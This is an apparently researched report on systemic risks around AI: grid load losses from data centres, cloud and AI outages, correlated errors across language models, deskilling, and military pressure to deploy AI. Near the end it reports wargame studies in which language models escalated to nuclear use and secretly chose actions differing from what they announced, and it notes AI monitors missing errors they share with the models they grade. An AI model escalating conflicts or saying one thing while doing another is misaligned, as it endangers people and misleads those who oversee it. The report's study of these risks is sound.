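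A data centre's uninterruptible power supply takes over the instant the voltage dips. Many of these systems run the servers from batteries and return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers, so the grid loses the load only briefly. Others store energy in a spinning flywheel and start a diesel engine. Staff usually have to switch these back to the grid by hand, so one short dip can take a site off the grid for a long time.

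Most of the loss in 2024, however, came from a control scheme that counts dips. Three dips within a minute typically trigger a transfer to backup power that lasts until someone manually reconnects the site. About 1,260 megawatts left the grid at the third dip and did not return for hours.

The scheme would not have triggered with a ten-second window, because no ten-second period contained three dips. Longer gaps between the utility's attempts to reconnect the line could also have prevented the loss. The utility's and the data centres' settings were each reasonable, but nobody had coordinated them.

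Shalin Savalia, who designs electrical systems at Amazon Web Services, explains in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* why so many sites reacted together. Companies copied designs from one campus to the next, with cautious settings that made sense when the industry was too small to affect the grid. Switching to batteries costs a data centre almost nothing, while losing a rack of servers is expensive. The result is an odd kind of common-cause failure, in which each safeguard works as intended but together they cause harm by acting at the same time.

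The 2024 loss did not endanger the grid. Voltage rose to 7% above normal because less power was flowing through the lines, and operators lowered it by switching off equipment that supports voltage. But if lightning struck several lines within a minute, data centres across a wider area might each register three dips and trigger the same counters, even if every line recovered.

### A larger loss in July 2026

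Dominion lost about 1,500 megawatts of load in the same way in February 2025, and much more in July 2026. According to Wharton, badly tightened bolts had apparently made a connector overheat in the July failure until a wire pulled free. The line tripped and reconnected several times, and 24 seconds after the first fault, data centres using 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power.

According to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the mid-Atlantic region, their disconnection raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts of load to disconnect about a minute later. The two losses add up to slightly more than the 3,800 to 3,900 megawatts that PJM and Dominion give as the total, and all these figures are preliminary. This was a small cascading failure, since data centres that had stayed connected through the original fault disconnected because others had done so.

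PJM's operators reduced generation and restored the balance within nine minutes, and the data centres returned to grid power within half an hour. People using AI services hosted in those data centres probably noticed nothing, because the servers kept running on backup power.

### How losing load changes the frequency

Alternating current in North America completes 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz, as long as generation matches demand. If demand suddenly falls, the surplus energy makes the generators spin faster, which raises the frequency.

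How fast it rises depends on the grid's inertia, the energy stored in its spinning machines. Engineers express this as an inertia constant, *H*, the number of seconds for which the stored energy could supply the grid's full capacity, *S*. An illustrative grid with a capacity of 100 gigawatts and an inertia constant of 4 seconds stores 4 × 100 = 400 gigawatt-seconds. Stored energy grows with the square of speed, so making the machines spin 1% faster takes about 2% more energy. If the grid loses a load of Δ*P*, the frequency therefore starts to rise at a rate of

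60 × Δ*P* ÷ (2 × *H* × *S*) hertz per second.

For a loss of 1.5 gigawatts, this is 60 × 1.5 ÷ 800, or about 0.11 hertz per second. American reliability rules let power stations on the eastern and Texas grids disconnect immediately at 61.8 hertz to protect their machinery. If many disconnected, the surplus of power could become a shortage and cause a blackout.

| Load lost | Initial rise in frequency | Time to reach 61.8 hertz if nothing responds |
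|---|---|---|
| 1.5 gigawatts | 0.11 hertz per second | 16 seconds |
| 3.8 gigawatts | 0.29 hertz per second | 6.3 seconds |
| 15 gigawatts | 1.1 hertz per second | 1.6 seconds |

Power stations start to reduce their output within seconds of a drop in demand, which is fast enough for a drop of 1.5 gigawatts but might not be for one of 15 gigawatts.

The real frequency changes were much smaller, peaking at 60.047 hertz in 2024 and 60.092 hertz in 2026. PJM was supplying almost exactly 100 gigawatts before the 2026 event, but its grid is part of a much larger one covering most of eastern North America. Within 30 seconds, the power flowing from PJM to its neighbours rose by about 3,200 megawatts. Texas has its own grid with few outside connections, so the illustrative figures describe Texas better than Virginia.

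PJM could conceivably lose 15 gigawatts of computing load in a single event by 2030. It already serves about 10 gigawatts of large computing sites and expects to add up to 30 more by then (PJM, 2026). The July 2026 event removed roughly 38% of the current total, and the same share of 40 gigawatts would be about 15. But a voltage dip weakens with distance, so one broken line would not affect sites spread across the whole region. A loss that large would probably require a storm that damaged many lines, or enough sites disconnecting at first to disturb the voltage over a wide area.

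Local voltage is likely to cause trouble before frequency does. In July 2026 the frequency stayed within a tenth of a hertz of normal, but the voltage rose so much that another 1,099 megawatts of load disconnected.

### New rules for large computing sites

In September 2025, NERC sent the power industry recommendations about large loads. The replies showed that companies generally lacked adequate procedures for data centres. NERC (2026) also noted that existing planning studies had not predicted the load losses.

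In May 2026 NERC followed up with its most serious type of alert, for only the third time, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments*. The alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), lists seven actions for grid companies, such as collecting data centres' protection settings and installing devices that record how the sites behave during faults. Companies had to report what they were doing, but they faced no penalty if they didn't take the actions.

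On 16 July, six days before the largest loss, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, ordered NERC to submit mandatory standards by the end of the year. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) explains that voluntary timelines did not give enough certainty. NERC submitted its proposal in November, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026).

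These first standards mostly concern connection procedures and data. They do not require data centres to "ride through" a fault (stay connected during a short voltage dip), which is the behaviour that matters most. NERC expects to add such a requirement in 2027. Texas has had one since 1 August 2026, and a NERC working group recommends it as a baseline for the rest of the country, according to Henry's *Large Load Risk*. PJM has asked FERC to approve its own ride-through rule, which would start in January 2027 and give existing sites another year to comply.

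The standards may also miss smaller sites. A draft in the spring covered sites of 20 megawatts or more, but the version that passed its final ballot in October covers only those of 50 or more, as Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. Thirty-eight sites of 40 megawatts each would be exempt, yet together they could drop as much load as Virginia lost in 2024.

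When a data centre stays connected during a grid disturbance, the disturbance can reach further into the building. Savalia writes that some existing sites cannot stay connected at all and that others would need design changes that take years, so PJM's one-year deadline looks ambitious. Wind and solar farms had the same problem. PJM agreed voluntary guidelines for them in 2019, and mandatory standards followed. Their experience suggests that the problem can be fixed, but that voluntary guidelines are too slow for an industry growing as fast as data centres.

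### Did data centres worsen the winter storm of 2026?

Winter Storm Fern hit much of the United States in late January 2026. At the peak, more than two million people across ten states were without power, according to PowerOutage.us. Most of the damage was caused by something other than the growing demand from AI.

More than 230,000 customers in Nashville lost power because ice brought down their lines, not because the region was short of electricity (Luke and Harrison, 2026, *Over a million people are losing power during a freezing snowstorm*). Switching off every data centre in Tennessee would not have reconnected them. A joint review by FERC and NERC found no significant disruption to the high-voltage system.

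The grid had less margin than this suggests. Power Magazine reports that grid operators declared 26 energy emergencies during the storm, two of them at the highest level, and that NERC's chief executive called it a near miss. At the highest level, operators may have to cut off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. Data centres add to demand at such times, so if the night had been slightly colder or a few more power stations had broken down, their demand could have forced operators to do this. Fern is therefore good evidence that data centres did not cause these outages, but it does little to show that they would be harmless in the next storm.

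Data centres could have helped if generation had run short. The US Department of Energy estimated that data centres and other large sites across the country had more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation. It gave grid operators in Texas, the Carolinas and PJM's region emergency authority to call on these generators. Utility Dive reported during the storm that PJM expected not to need them.

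ERCOT (2026), the Texas grid operator, estimated that cryptocurrency miners cut their demand by about 4,100 megawatts during the storm, while other data centres cut theirs by only 170. Miners can stop at any moment and lose only the income from those hours, whereas a data centre may be processing a bank's payments. The other data centres may also have been using less power to begin with, so the gap does not only reflect how willing owners were to cut demand.

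The federal government used the same emergency powers again in summer, with an order that let PJM call on data centres' backup power from 30 June to 3 July, according to The Energy Mag's *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave* (2026). PJM's operations summary for July lists four hot weather alerts and two warnings that it might need backup generators.

A data centre that runs its backup generators to help the grid has less diesel left if the grid fails anyway, and fuel lorries might struggle to reach it after an ice storm. A grid operator may count the generators as emergency supply while the data centre's customers count them as protection against outages, even though fuel used for one purpose is no longer available for the other.

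### AI that uses less power when the grid is short

Reducing a data centre's work is usually better than burning diesel. Training a model can often wait a few hours, and a company can move some other tasks to another region. In August 2025 Google agreed to shift non-urgent machine learning away from times when the grids of the Tennessee Valley Authority and Indiana Michigan Power are strained. Luke and Harrison cite a finding that the American grid could handle about 100 gigawatts of extra demand without new power stations or lines if data centres were flexible. In November 2026 several grid operators proposed connection rules based partly on flexible demand, according to Howland (2026), *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*.

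A trial in Phoenix showed that the idea can work on a small scale. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo et al., 2025) describes how software cut the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips by 25% for three hours while keeping its jobs within agreed performance limits. But a cluster of that size uses a few hundred kilowatts, and the largest AI sites use hundreds of megawatts or more. Owners of expensive chips also want to keep them busy, and a company racing to finish a model might prefer to pay a penalty than cut its power use.

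Flexibility would make AI services slower or less available during some storms, but in a planned way that protects hospitals and homes. It could also make a new kind of attack possible. If a few software companies controlled the power use of many data centres, an attacker who broke into one of those companies might switch gigawatts of load off and on at will. No such attack is known, and limits on how fast each site can change its demand would reduce the danger.

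### Crop failures, displacement and strained governments

Climate change could also affect AI risk over decades, through food supplies, migration and politics. There is reasonable evidence for the first links in this chain. In *Changing risks of simultaneous global breadbasket failure*, Gaupp and colleagues (2019) compared the weather in the world's main farming regions before and after 1990. They found that the risk of bad conditions in several regions at once had risen for wheat, maize and soybeans, though not for rice. Simultaneous failures are particularly dangerous because countries normally make up a shortage by importing from places with a good harvest. The World Bank estimated in its *Groundswell* report (2021) that climate change could lead up to 216 million people to move within their own countries by 2050, and that early action could reduce that number by as much as 80%.

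The link to conflict is more contested. *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict* (Hsiang, Burke and Miguel, 2013) combined 60 studies and found that a shift of one standard deviation towards heat or extreme rainfall raised the frequency of conflict between groups by about 14%. In reply, *One effect to rule them all?* (Buhaug and colleagues, 2014) argued that the studies were too different to combine and that the choice of studies had affected the result.

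In *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (2019), Mach and colleagues tried to settle the dispute by questioning 11 experts who disagreed with each other. The experts' best estimates were that climate had influenced 3% to 20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. They judged poverty and weak governments to be much more important. They estimated a 13% chance that 2°C of warming would substantially increase conflict risk, and a 26% chance that 4°C would.

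A government with strong state capacity, the ability to carry out its decisions, can import grain and house displaced people before a drought turns into a conflict. A weak government may lose money and public trust with each disaster, which leaves it less able to handle the next. Homer-Dixon and colleagues described this pattern of accumulating stress.

Very little evidence links climate-related conflict to AI risk. A government dealing with food riots could plausibly have less money and attention for testing AI systems, or buy an unreliable system to ration aid because it was short of staff. But Mach and colleagues' estimates concern conflict within countries, mostly poor ones. The companies that build the most advanced AI are in the United States and China, which can afford to import food and would probably keep functioning through a bad harvest. Climate stress in a poor country is therefore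 more likely to increase harm from misuse or badly chosen AI services there than to make a leading developer lose control of its models.

The United States and China could still be affected indirectly, for example if a food crisis led to export bans and a wider breakdown in cooperation. The helium shortage showed how quickly governments restrict exports when supplies are short. No comparable episode shows a climate shock weakening AI oversight, so any estimate of the size of that effect would be a guess.

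## Essential services that come to depend on AI

A storm or a war does more harm if the AI that hospitals, utilities and emergency services use fails during their response. Staff lose the tool when they have the most work and the least time to replace it. The loss of Yandex's chatbots in October did little harm, but companies that run power and water systems now use AI for much more serious work.

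### How far operators rely on AI

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that AI is becoming essential to managing the American power grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communication networks. They contrast a bank, where a failed AI model may send a customer a needless fraud alert, with an electricity or water company, where a failed AI control system may cut off power or water.

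Essential services depend on some uses of AI much more than others. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, lists examples from American infrastructure, including dashboards for control systems, software that manages load in real time and, recently, groups of AI agents that advise on decisions. Staff can go back to the instruments a dashboard summarised if it fails, but someone has to take over almost at once if the software that balances load fails.

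Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to gradually replace workers, which would leave fewer chances for people to step in. They propose applying established methods for making technology resilient now, before AI is so embedded that changes become too expensive. They note that utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. That history is a good argument for adding protection early, but a weaker one against adopting AI, since utilities kept the connections despite the attacks.

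The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wants the US government to treat the AI sector itself as critical infrastructure. The sector would then get the same coordination arrangements as power and water companies.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The two best-documented precedents for a sudden failure across many essential services did not involve a failure of AI. The first came from CrowdStrike, whose Falcon security software watches computers for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent Windows computers a file of new detection settings, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

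The settings required 21 inputs, but the program on each computer supplied only 20. The Hacker News (2024) describes this mismatch as the most prominent of several shortcomings behind the crash. When the program tried to read the missing input, it read memory outside its limits. Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the error crashed the whole computer. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* explains that CrowdStrike had relied on tests from March.

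CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft figures cited in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. But many belonged to organisations that people depend on. Television stations went off air, flights were disrupted and hospitals cancelled appointments, according to The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*.

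Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that had already crashed. They kept restarting and crashing, and technicians had to fix many of them by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows sensors were online again by 29 July, ten days after the crashes began.

### The Amazon cloud failure of October 2025

The second precedent began with a disruption to one database service at AWS, Amazon's cloud company, which AWS describes in unusual detail in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Many other AWS services in northern Virginia rely on this database and find it through DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. Three copies of a program, each in a separate availability zone, kept the database's directory entry up to date.

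Late on 19 October, one copy was running unusually slowly. Another copy applied a newer list of addresses and began deleting old lists. The slow copy then overwrote the new list with its own outdated one, which the other copy deleted. This left the entry empty, so nothing new could connect to the database.

Engineers restored the entry after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours. While the database was unreachable, AWS's servers gradually lost their registration with the system that manages them. That system then tried to register them all again, but there were so many that the attempts timed out. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system by trial and error. New servers then waited hours for their network settings. An automatic health check also wrongly removed some working equipment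 from service.

Ookla, which runs the outage tracker Downdetector, received more than 17 million reports of problems at 3,500 organisations, according to *A single point of failure triggered the Amazon outage affecting millions*. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) names Slack and Snapchat among the services affected. Servers that were already running kept running, and customers with database copies in other regions could still use those copies.

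### What carries over to AI

An AI company can also change a product for thousands of customers at once. If a faulty new version of a model controls equipment or edits records, withdrawing it will not undo what it has already done. Recovery could take far longer than finding the fault, as it did in the CrowdStrike and AWS outages.

The AWS failure also shows how a backup can fail when a system returns bad data instead of going down. AWS's customer support site switched to another region as planned. AWS had designed the site to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond, but the system responded with invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers. An AI model that gives wrong outputs may similarly fail to trigger a fallback designed for outages.

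Both failures happened on ordinary days. If the CrowdStrike update had arrived during an ice storm, technicians would have had to reach the crashed computers over frozen roads, and hospitals would have had more patients to treat without their records.

Constellation Research's *AWS delivers outage post mortem* says that automation both caused the AWS outage and made recovery harder, and asks what will happen when AI agents make the decisions. In response to the outage, AWS is limiting how much equipment its health check can remove at a time. A utility could put a similar limit on an AI agent as a safeguard.

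### AI outages in 2026

AI services also fail often without any outside shock. According to tbreak, a login fault locked people out of Anthropic's Claude worldwide on 2 March 2026, although developers could still reach the model directly. The OECD's *Major Outage Disrupts Anthropic's Claude AI Services* (2026) records another large Claude outage on 23 June, and its *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026) records one at OpenAI in July.

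Ookla counted the days when an AI app drew more than ten times its median number of problem reports. The total across four major apps rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and 39 of the 51 were for Claude (Advanced Television, *AI risk surface has shifted*, 2026). Some of the rise may be due to more users filing reports, since Ookla used one median for the whole period.

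On 3 September, ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok all failed within a few hours. Claude's incident lasted from 13:26 to 16:23 UTC (Cornelißen, *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok*, 2026), and ChatGPT's lasted from 14:43 to 16:55 (Monitor, *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini*, 2026). Reports disagree about whether Google's Gemini also failed.

PCWPlus' *Közel 8 órát állt a ChatGPT* puts downtime over 90 days (2,160 hours) at nearly 8 hours for ChatGPT and 13 hours for Claude. If the two services failed independently, they would be expected to be down together for about three minutes in that period (13 × 8 ÷ 2,160 hours). On 3 September they were down together for 100 minutes. But this is only one day, which attracted attention because it was unusual, and outages may cluster at busy times without sharing a cause.

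CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that the companies have not identified a common cause. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026) suggests that the rivals may share cloud or network suppliers, or that users leaving one service may have overloaded the next. In either case, a hospital that plans to switch to a rival model in an emergency may find that the rival is down too. A smaller model may be a better backup, since Claude's Sonnet model kept working while the larger Opus did not.

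The harm on 3 September was slight. Monitor remarked that, surprisingly, the world did not stop.

### When different models make the same mistake

A second model is useful as a check only if it is often right when the first is wrong. Two copies of one model are a poor check on each other. If *n* forecasters' errors all have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, together they are worth about

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

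independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model. Ten copies are therefore worth 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4 independent forecasters. Grid operators who all consult the same model get little of the protection that separate judgements would give them.

Using models from different companies may not help much. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. By the same formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

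That figure probably overstates how similar the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising event gives every forecaster a large error in the same direction. Two people who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had nothing else in common.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors matched, even when they came from different companies.

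Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, partly because they marked shared mistakes as correct. This is a problem for companies that use one AI to monitor another, since the monitor may miss errors it would have made itself.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) object that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. When they allowed for difficulty, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and in some cases models agreed less than expected. But they had to infer a question's difficulty from how many models got it wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, this method treats the question as hard and hides the similarity. OpenAI's models seemed unrelated when they were the only ones in the data, but their similarity became visible when Jo and colleagues added models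 from other companies.

The objection helps explain why models fail on the same questions, but it matters less to someone who needs a backup. If both models get a question wrong, the backup has failed, whatever the reason. The reason does affect the remedy, because switching to a different model may help if the first two share a blind spot, but not if the question is hard for every model.

More recent results suggest that choosing a backup model carefully helps somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models, including some released this year. It measured how similar the models' writing was by compressing their answers together, then checked how often the models made the same mistakes on ten other tests. On a scale from 0 (no more agreement than chance) to 1 (the maximum possible), the most similar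 pairs scored 0.167. The least similar pairs scored 0.086, about half as much but still above chance. The paper did not test whether dissimilar models work better as a team.

### When people lose the skill to take over

The most obvious fallback is for people to do the work themselves, but they would need to keep the necessary skills, and a study of colonoscopy suggests that they may lose them quickly. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

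The team compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after the team adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may explain the drop. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and busier doctors may have missed more adenomas. Deskilling alone also doesn't easily explain why doctors using AI in the second period found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, less than the 28.4% they had found without it in the first. If the only change had been a loss of unaided skill, the rate with AI should probably have been higher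 than 28.4%.

The study therefore gives reason to worry that AI weakens skill, but doesn't prove it. Even if it does, the risk would stay hidden until the AI stops working, and patients may still benefit overall until then.

### How AI helps in an emergency

AI can also reduce the harm from a disaster. Officials at the US Department of Energy say it is helping them find weak points in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another (Federal News Network, *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations*, 2026). This information could help repair crews decide what to restore first.

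*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez et al., 2023) tested software that checks stroke patients' brain scans for a blocked artery and alerts doctors by phone if it finds one. Four hospitals in the Houston area started using it at different times, in random order. Among 243 patients who had a clot removed, the time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell by about 11 minutes. Brain tissue dies quickly during a stroke, so this may matter a great deal, although patients did not leave hospital any sooner.

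The hospitals could also cope if the software failed, because doctors could read the scans as they had before, though they would lose the time it had saved. The risk is greater if a hospital keeps fewer specialists on call because the software has made them faster.

### When dependence raises net harm

Whether AI makes an emergency better or worse overall depends on how much it helps while it works, how much its failure hurts and how often it fails. Let *b* be the harm that AI prevents in each hour that it works during an emergency. Let *c* be the extra harm in each hour that it is down, compared with a service that never adopted it, and let *u* be the share of the emergency for which it is down. Dependence raises net harm if

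*u* × *c* > (1 − *u*) × *b*.

| Share of the emergency for which AI is down | How many times larger *c* must be than *b* for net harm |
|---|---|
| 0.6% | 166 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 50% | 1 |

Whether AI is worth using in an emergency depends on its downtime during emergencies, which may be much higher than its average downtime. Claude was down for 13 hours in 90 days, or about 0.6% of the time. At that rate, AI would be worth using in most emergencies, even if its failures were quite harmful. But if the same storm cuts off both a city and the data centre that runs its AI, the AI might be down for half the emergency or more.

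When many essential services rely on the same AI supplier, one fault or attack can disrupt many of them at once. Each failure also does more harm. A hospital that loses its AI can normally send patients elsewhere, but not if the neighbouring hospitals relied on the same model and have lost it too. A second supplier helps only if it does not depend on the same cloud, power grid or network as the first. If the model is giving wrong answers, the backup also needs to be one that does not make the same mistakes.

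Without a fallback, *c* can be very large. A water company could keep a simpler control program on its own computers and have staff run the system without AI for a day every few months. These drills would show whether staff still had the skills and give them practice before an emergency. A company can also release AI updates to a few sites first, as CrowdStrike began doing after its own failure, so that it can catch a fault while most customers still have a working version.

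A fallback helps little if it takes longer to start than the emergency allows. A tax office can wait a day for its AI to return, and a stroke team can go back to reading scans without AI within minutes. If the software that balances a power grid fails, there may be only seconds to replace it, so the replacement has to be automatic and already running. Dependence on AI is most likely to raise net harm where a service has to respond within seconds, has no replacement ready and shares its AI supplier with the services that would otherwise help it.

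## War, nuclear crises and pressure to deploy AI

War can weaken the safeguards on AI, because an army that is fighting may have to use a system it has barely tested or go without, while a hospital or power company can spend months testing one and preparing a fallback. The AI that armies and intelligence agencies use could in turn make a war more likely or harder to stop. Much of the case for both effects rests on reasoning rather than evidence, because governments keep most military uses of AI secret and there are few if any real examples of AI informing decisions in a nuclear crisis.

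### How war can weaken AI safeguards

Some of the best evidence that war creates pressure to deploy AI comes from Ukraine, where both armies jam radio links and satellite navigation. A drone that loses contact with its pilot must either abort its mission or continue autonomously. According to *Converging Risks* (2026) by the Federation of American Scientists, a US think tank, jamming pushes armies to rely more on autonomy, and their opponents then look for ways to fool the new software. This contest leads armies to deploy AI quickly, often without improving their testing to match. The Federation gives no figures for how much testing armies skip.

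With less testing, rare faults are more likely to go unnoticed. If a system passes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, its testers can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. After 300 trials without a failure, they can be equally confident only that it fails less than about once in 100 uses. Even the longer test is weak evidence of reliability in combat if the trials don't resemble combat, and the Federation observes that standard tests rarely include an opponent who is trying to deceive the system.

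Secrecy means fewer people can notice a problem. Outside researchers cannot check classified results, and a developer may not see how an army uses its model. Rivalry adds pressure to deploy AI even before fighting starts. The Federation warns that organisations may judge their success by how many AI systems they put into service, which rewards early deployment.

War can also improve AI. If an army's software mistakes friendly vehicles for enemy ones, the army will find out quickly and have a strong reason to fix the fault. But combat mostly exposes frequent faults, and one that appears once in thousands of uses may stay hidden until it does serious damage.

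The Iran war adds little evidence that war leads to rushed AI deployment. The Federation mentions it when discussing AI that recommends targets, and suggests that small errors in such systems can accumulate and erode operators' trust. That is a reason to worry about AI in combat, but it doesn't show that the war shortened anyone's testing. Drone and targeting software is also very different from the general-purpose models most likely to pose a risk of loss of control. War would raise that risk much only if the pressure to deploy reached the companies that build those models.

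### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) has already pressured one of those companies, Anthropic. In February 2026 the two disagreed over how the military could use Anthropic's Claude models. The Pentagon wanted them for autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, and Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions.

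The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the government also ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company and told military contractors not to do even unrelated business with it.

In August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic was unlawful retaliation (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the label in a separate case, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may now be more careful about publicising disputes with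 the Pentagon. If so, the public would be less likely to learn when a government presses a developer to drop a safeguard.

The dispute is good evidence that a government will punish a developer for keeping limits on military use. It is weaker evidence about the effects of war, because the disagreement arose in February, before the war with Iran began on the last day of that month. It also concerned what the military could do with Claude, and had little to do with how carefully Anthropic tested it. Looser limits would most directly affect misuse and harm from unreliable weapons. Loss of control would become more likely only if military customers also gained influence over when companies release their models and how they supervise them.

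### False warnings and shorter decisions

In 1983 a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning false. The Federation worries that AI would make such a judgement harder, because analysts often cannot trace how a model produced its output, and people under time pressure tend to defer to output that seems certain.

How much an officer should trust an alarm depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. Let *a* be the chance of an attack on a given day and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a day without one. If the system detects 99% of real attacks, the chance that an alarm is real is

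0.99*a* ÷ (0.99*a* + *f*(1 − *a*)).

In the table below, which uses invented figures, the chance of an attack is one in a million per day in calm times and one in 1,000 per day in a crisis.

| How often the system gives a false alarm | Chance that an alarm is real in calm times | Chance that an alarm is real in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day in 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 day in 10,000 | 1% | 91% |

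An officer who dismisses every alarm in calm times will almost always be right, but in a crisis an alarm from the same system is as likely to be real as false. This makes a false alarm much more dangerous during a crisis.

A crisis may also make the system less accurate. Troop movements, jamming and deliberate deception would cause a severe distribution shift for a model trained on peacetime data. If false alarms became ten times as common, at one day in 100, an alarm during a crisis would have only a 9% chance of being real. Leaders who trusted the peacetime error rate would still put that chance at 50%.

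AI may also shorten the time available for such judgements. Armies that can analyse information faster may expect their leaders to respond faster, and leaders may fear that a delay will give the other side an advantage. The Federation considers this the most important way present-day AI affects stability between nuclear powers. The argument is reasonable, but nobody has measured the effect in a real crisis.

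### Threats to hidden nuclear forces

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side believing that some of its weapons would survive a surprise attack. Countries therefore hide missiles on submarines and on lorries that move around. AI could make these missiles easier to find by combining satellite images, sonar recordings and other data that human analysts could not search in time.

An attacker would need to find all of a country's hidden launchers. If there are ten and the attacker has a 90% chance of locating each one, the chance of locating all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The attacker would need a 99% chance for each launcher to have a 90% chance of finding them all, and would then still have to destroy them. This calculation assumes that finding one launcher doesn't make finding the others more likely. A new method that defeated one type of camouflage might expose all ten at once, which would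 be a common-cause failure of the country's deterrent.

Fear of such a method could be dangerous even if the method didn't exist. A government that thought its missiles were exposed might disperse them, give local commanders more authority or launch on an early warning. Its rival would struggle to prove that it lacked this ability, because outsiders cannot easily inspect an AI system. Conventional strikes could also raise fears of a nuclear attack. The Federation notes that striking radars or command posts may look like preparation for one, because many of them serve both conventional and nuclear forces.

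### Human control of nuclear launch

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The seven are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, and the two that have not said so are Israel and North Korea.

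These commitments are valuable because they rule out the simplest way a machine could launch a weapon by accident. But other countries cannot easily verify them, and they don't prevent AI from influencing the decision to launch. A president who ordered a launch because of a false AI warning would still have kept the commitment. Researchers have therefore begun to test what advice language models give in a nuclear crisis.

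### Simulated nuclear crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which five language models, all now far out of date, acted for invented countries in a wargame. All five showed some escalation, and some used nuclear weapons, according to a summary by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. The most aggressive model was the only one not trained with human feedback, a common way to make models less harmful.

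In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate tournament with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, for a total of 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself.

On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, with options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, meaning an attack on the enemy's homeland.

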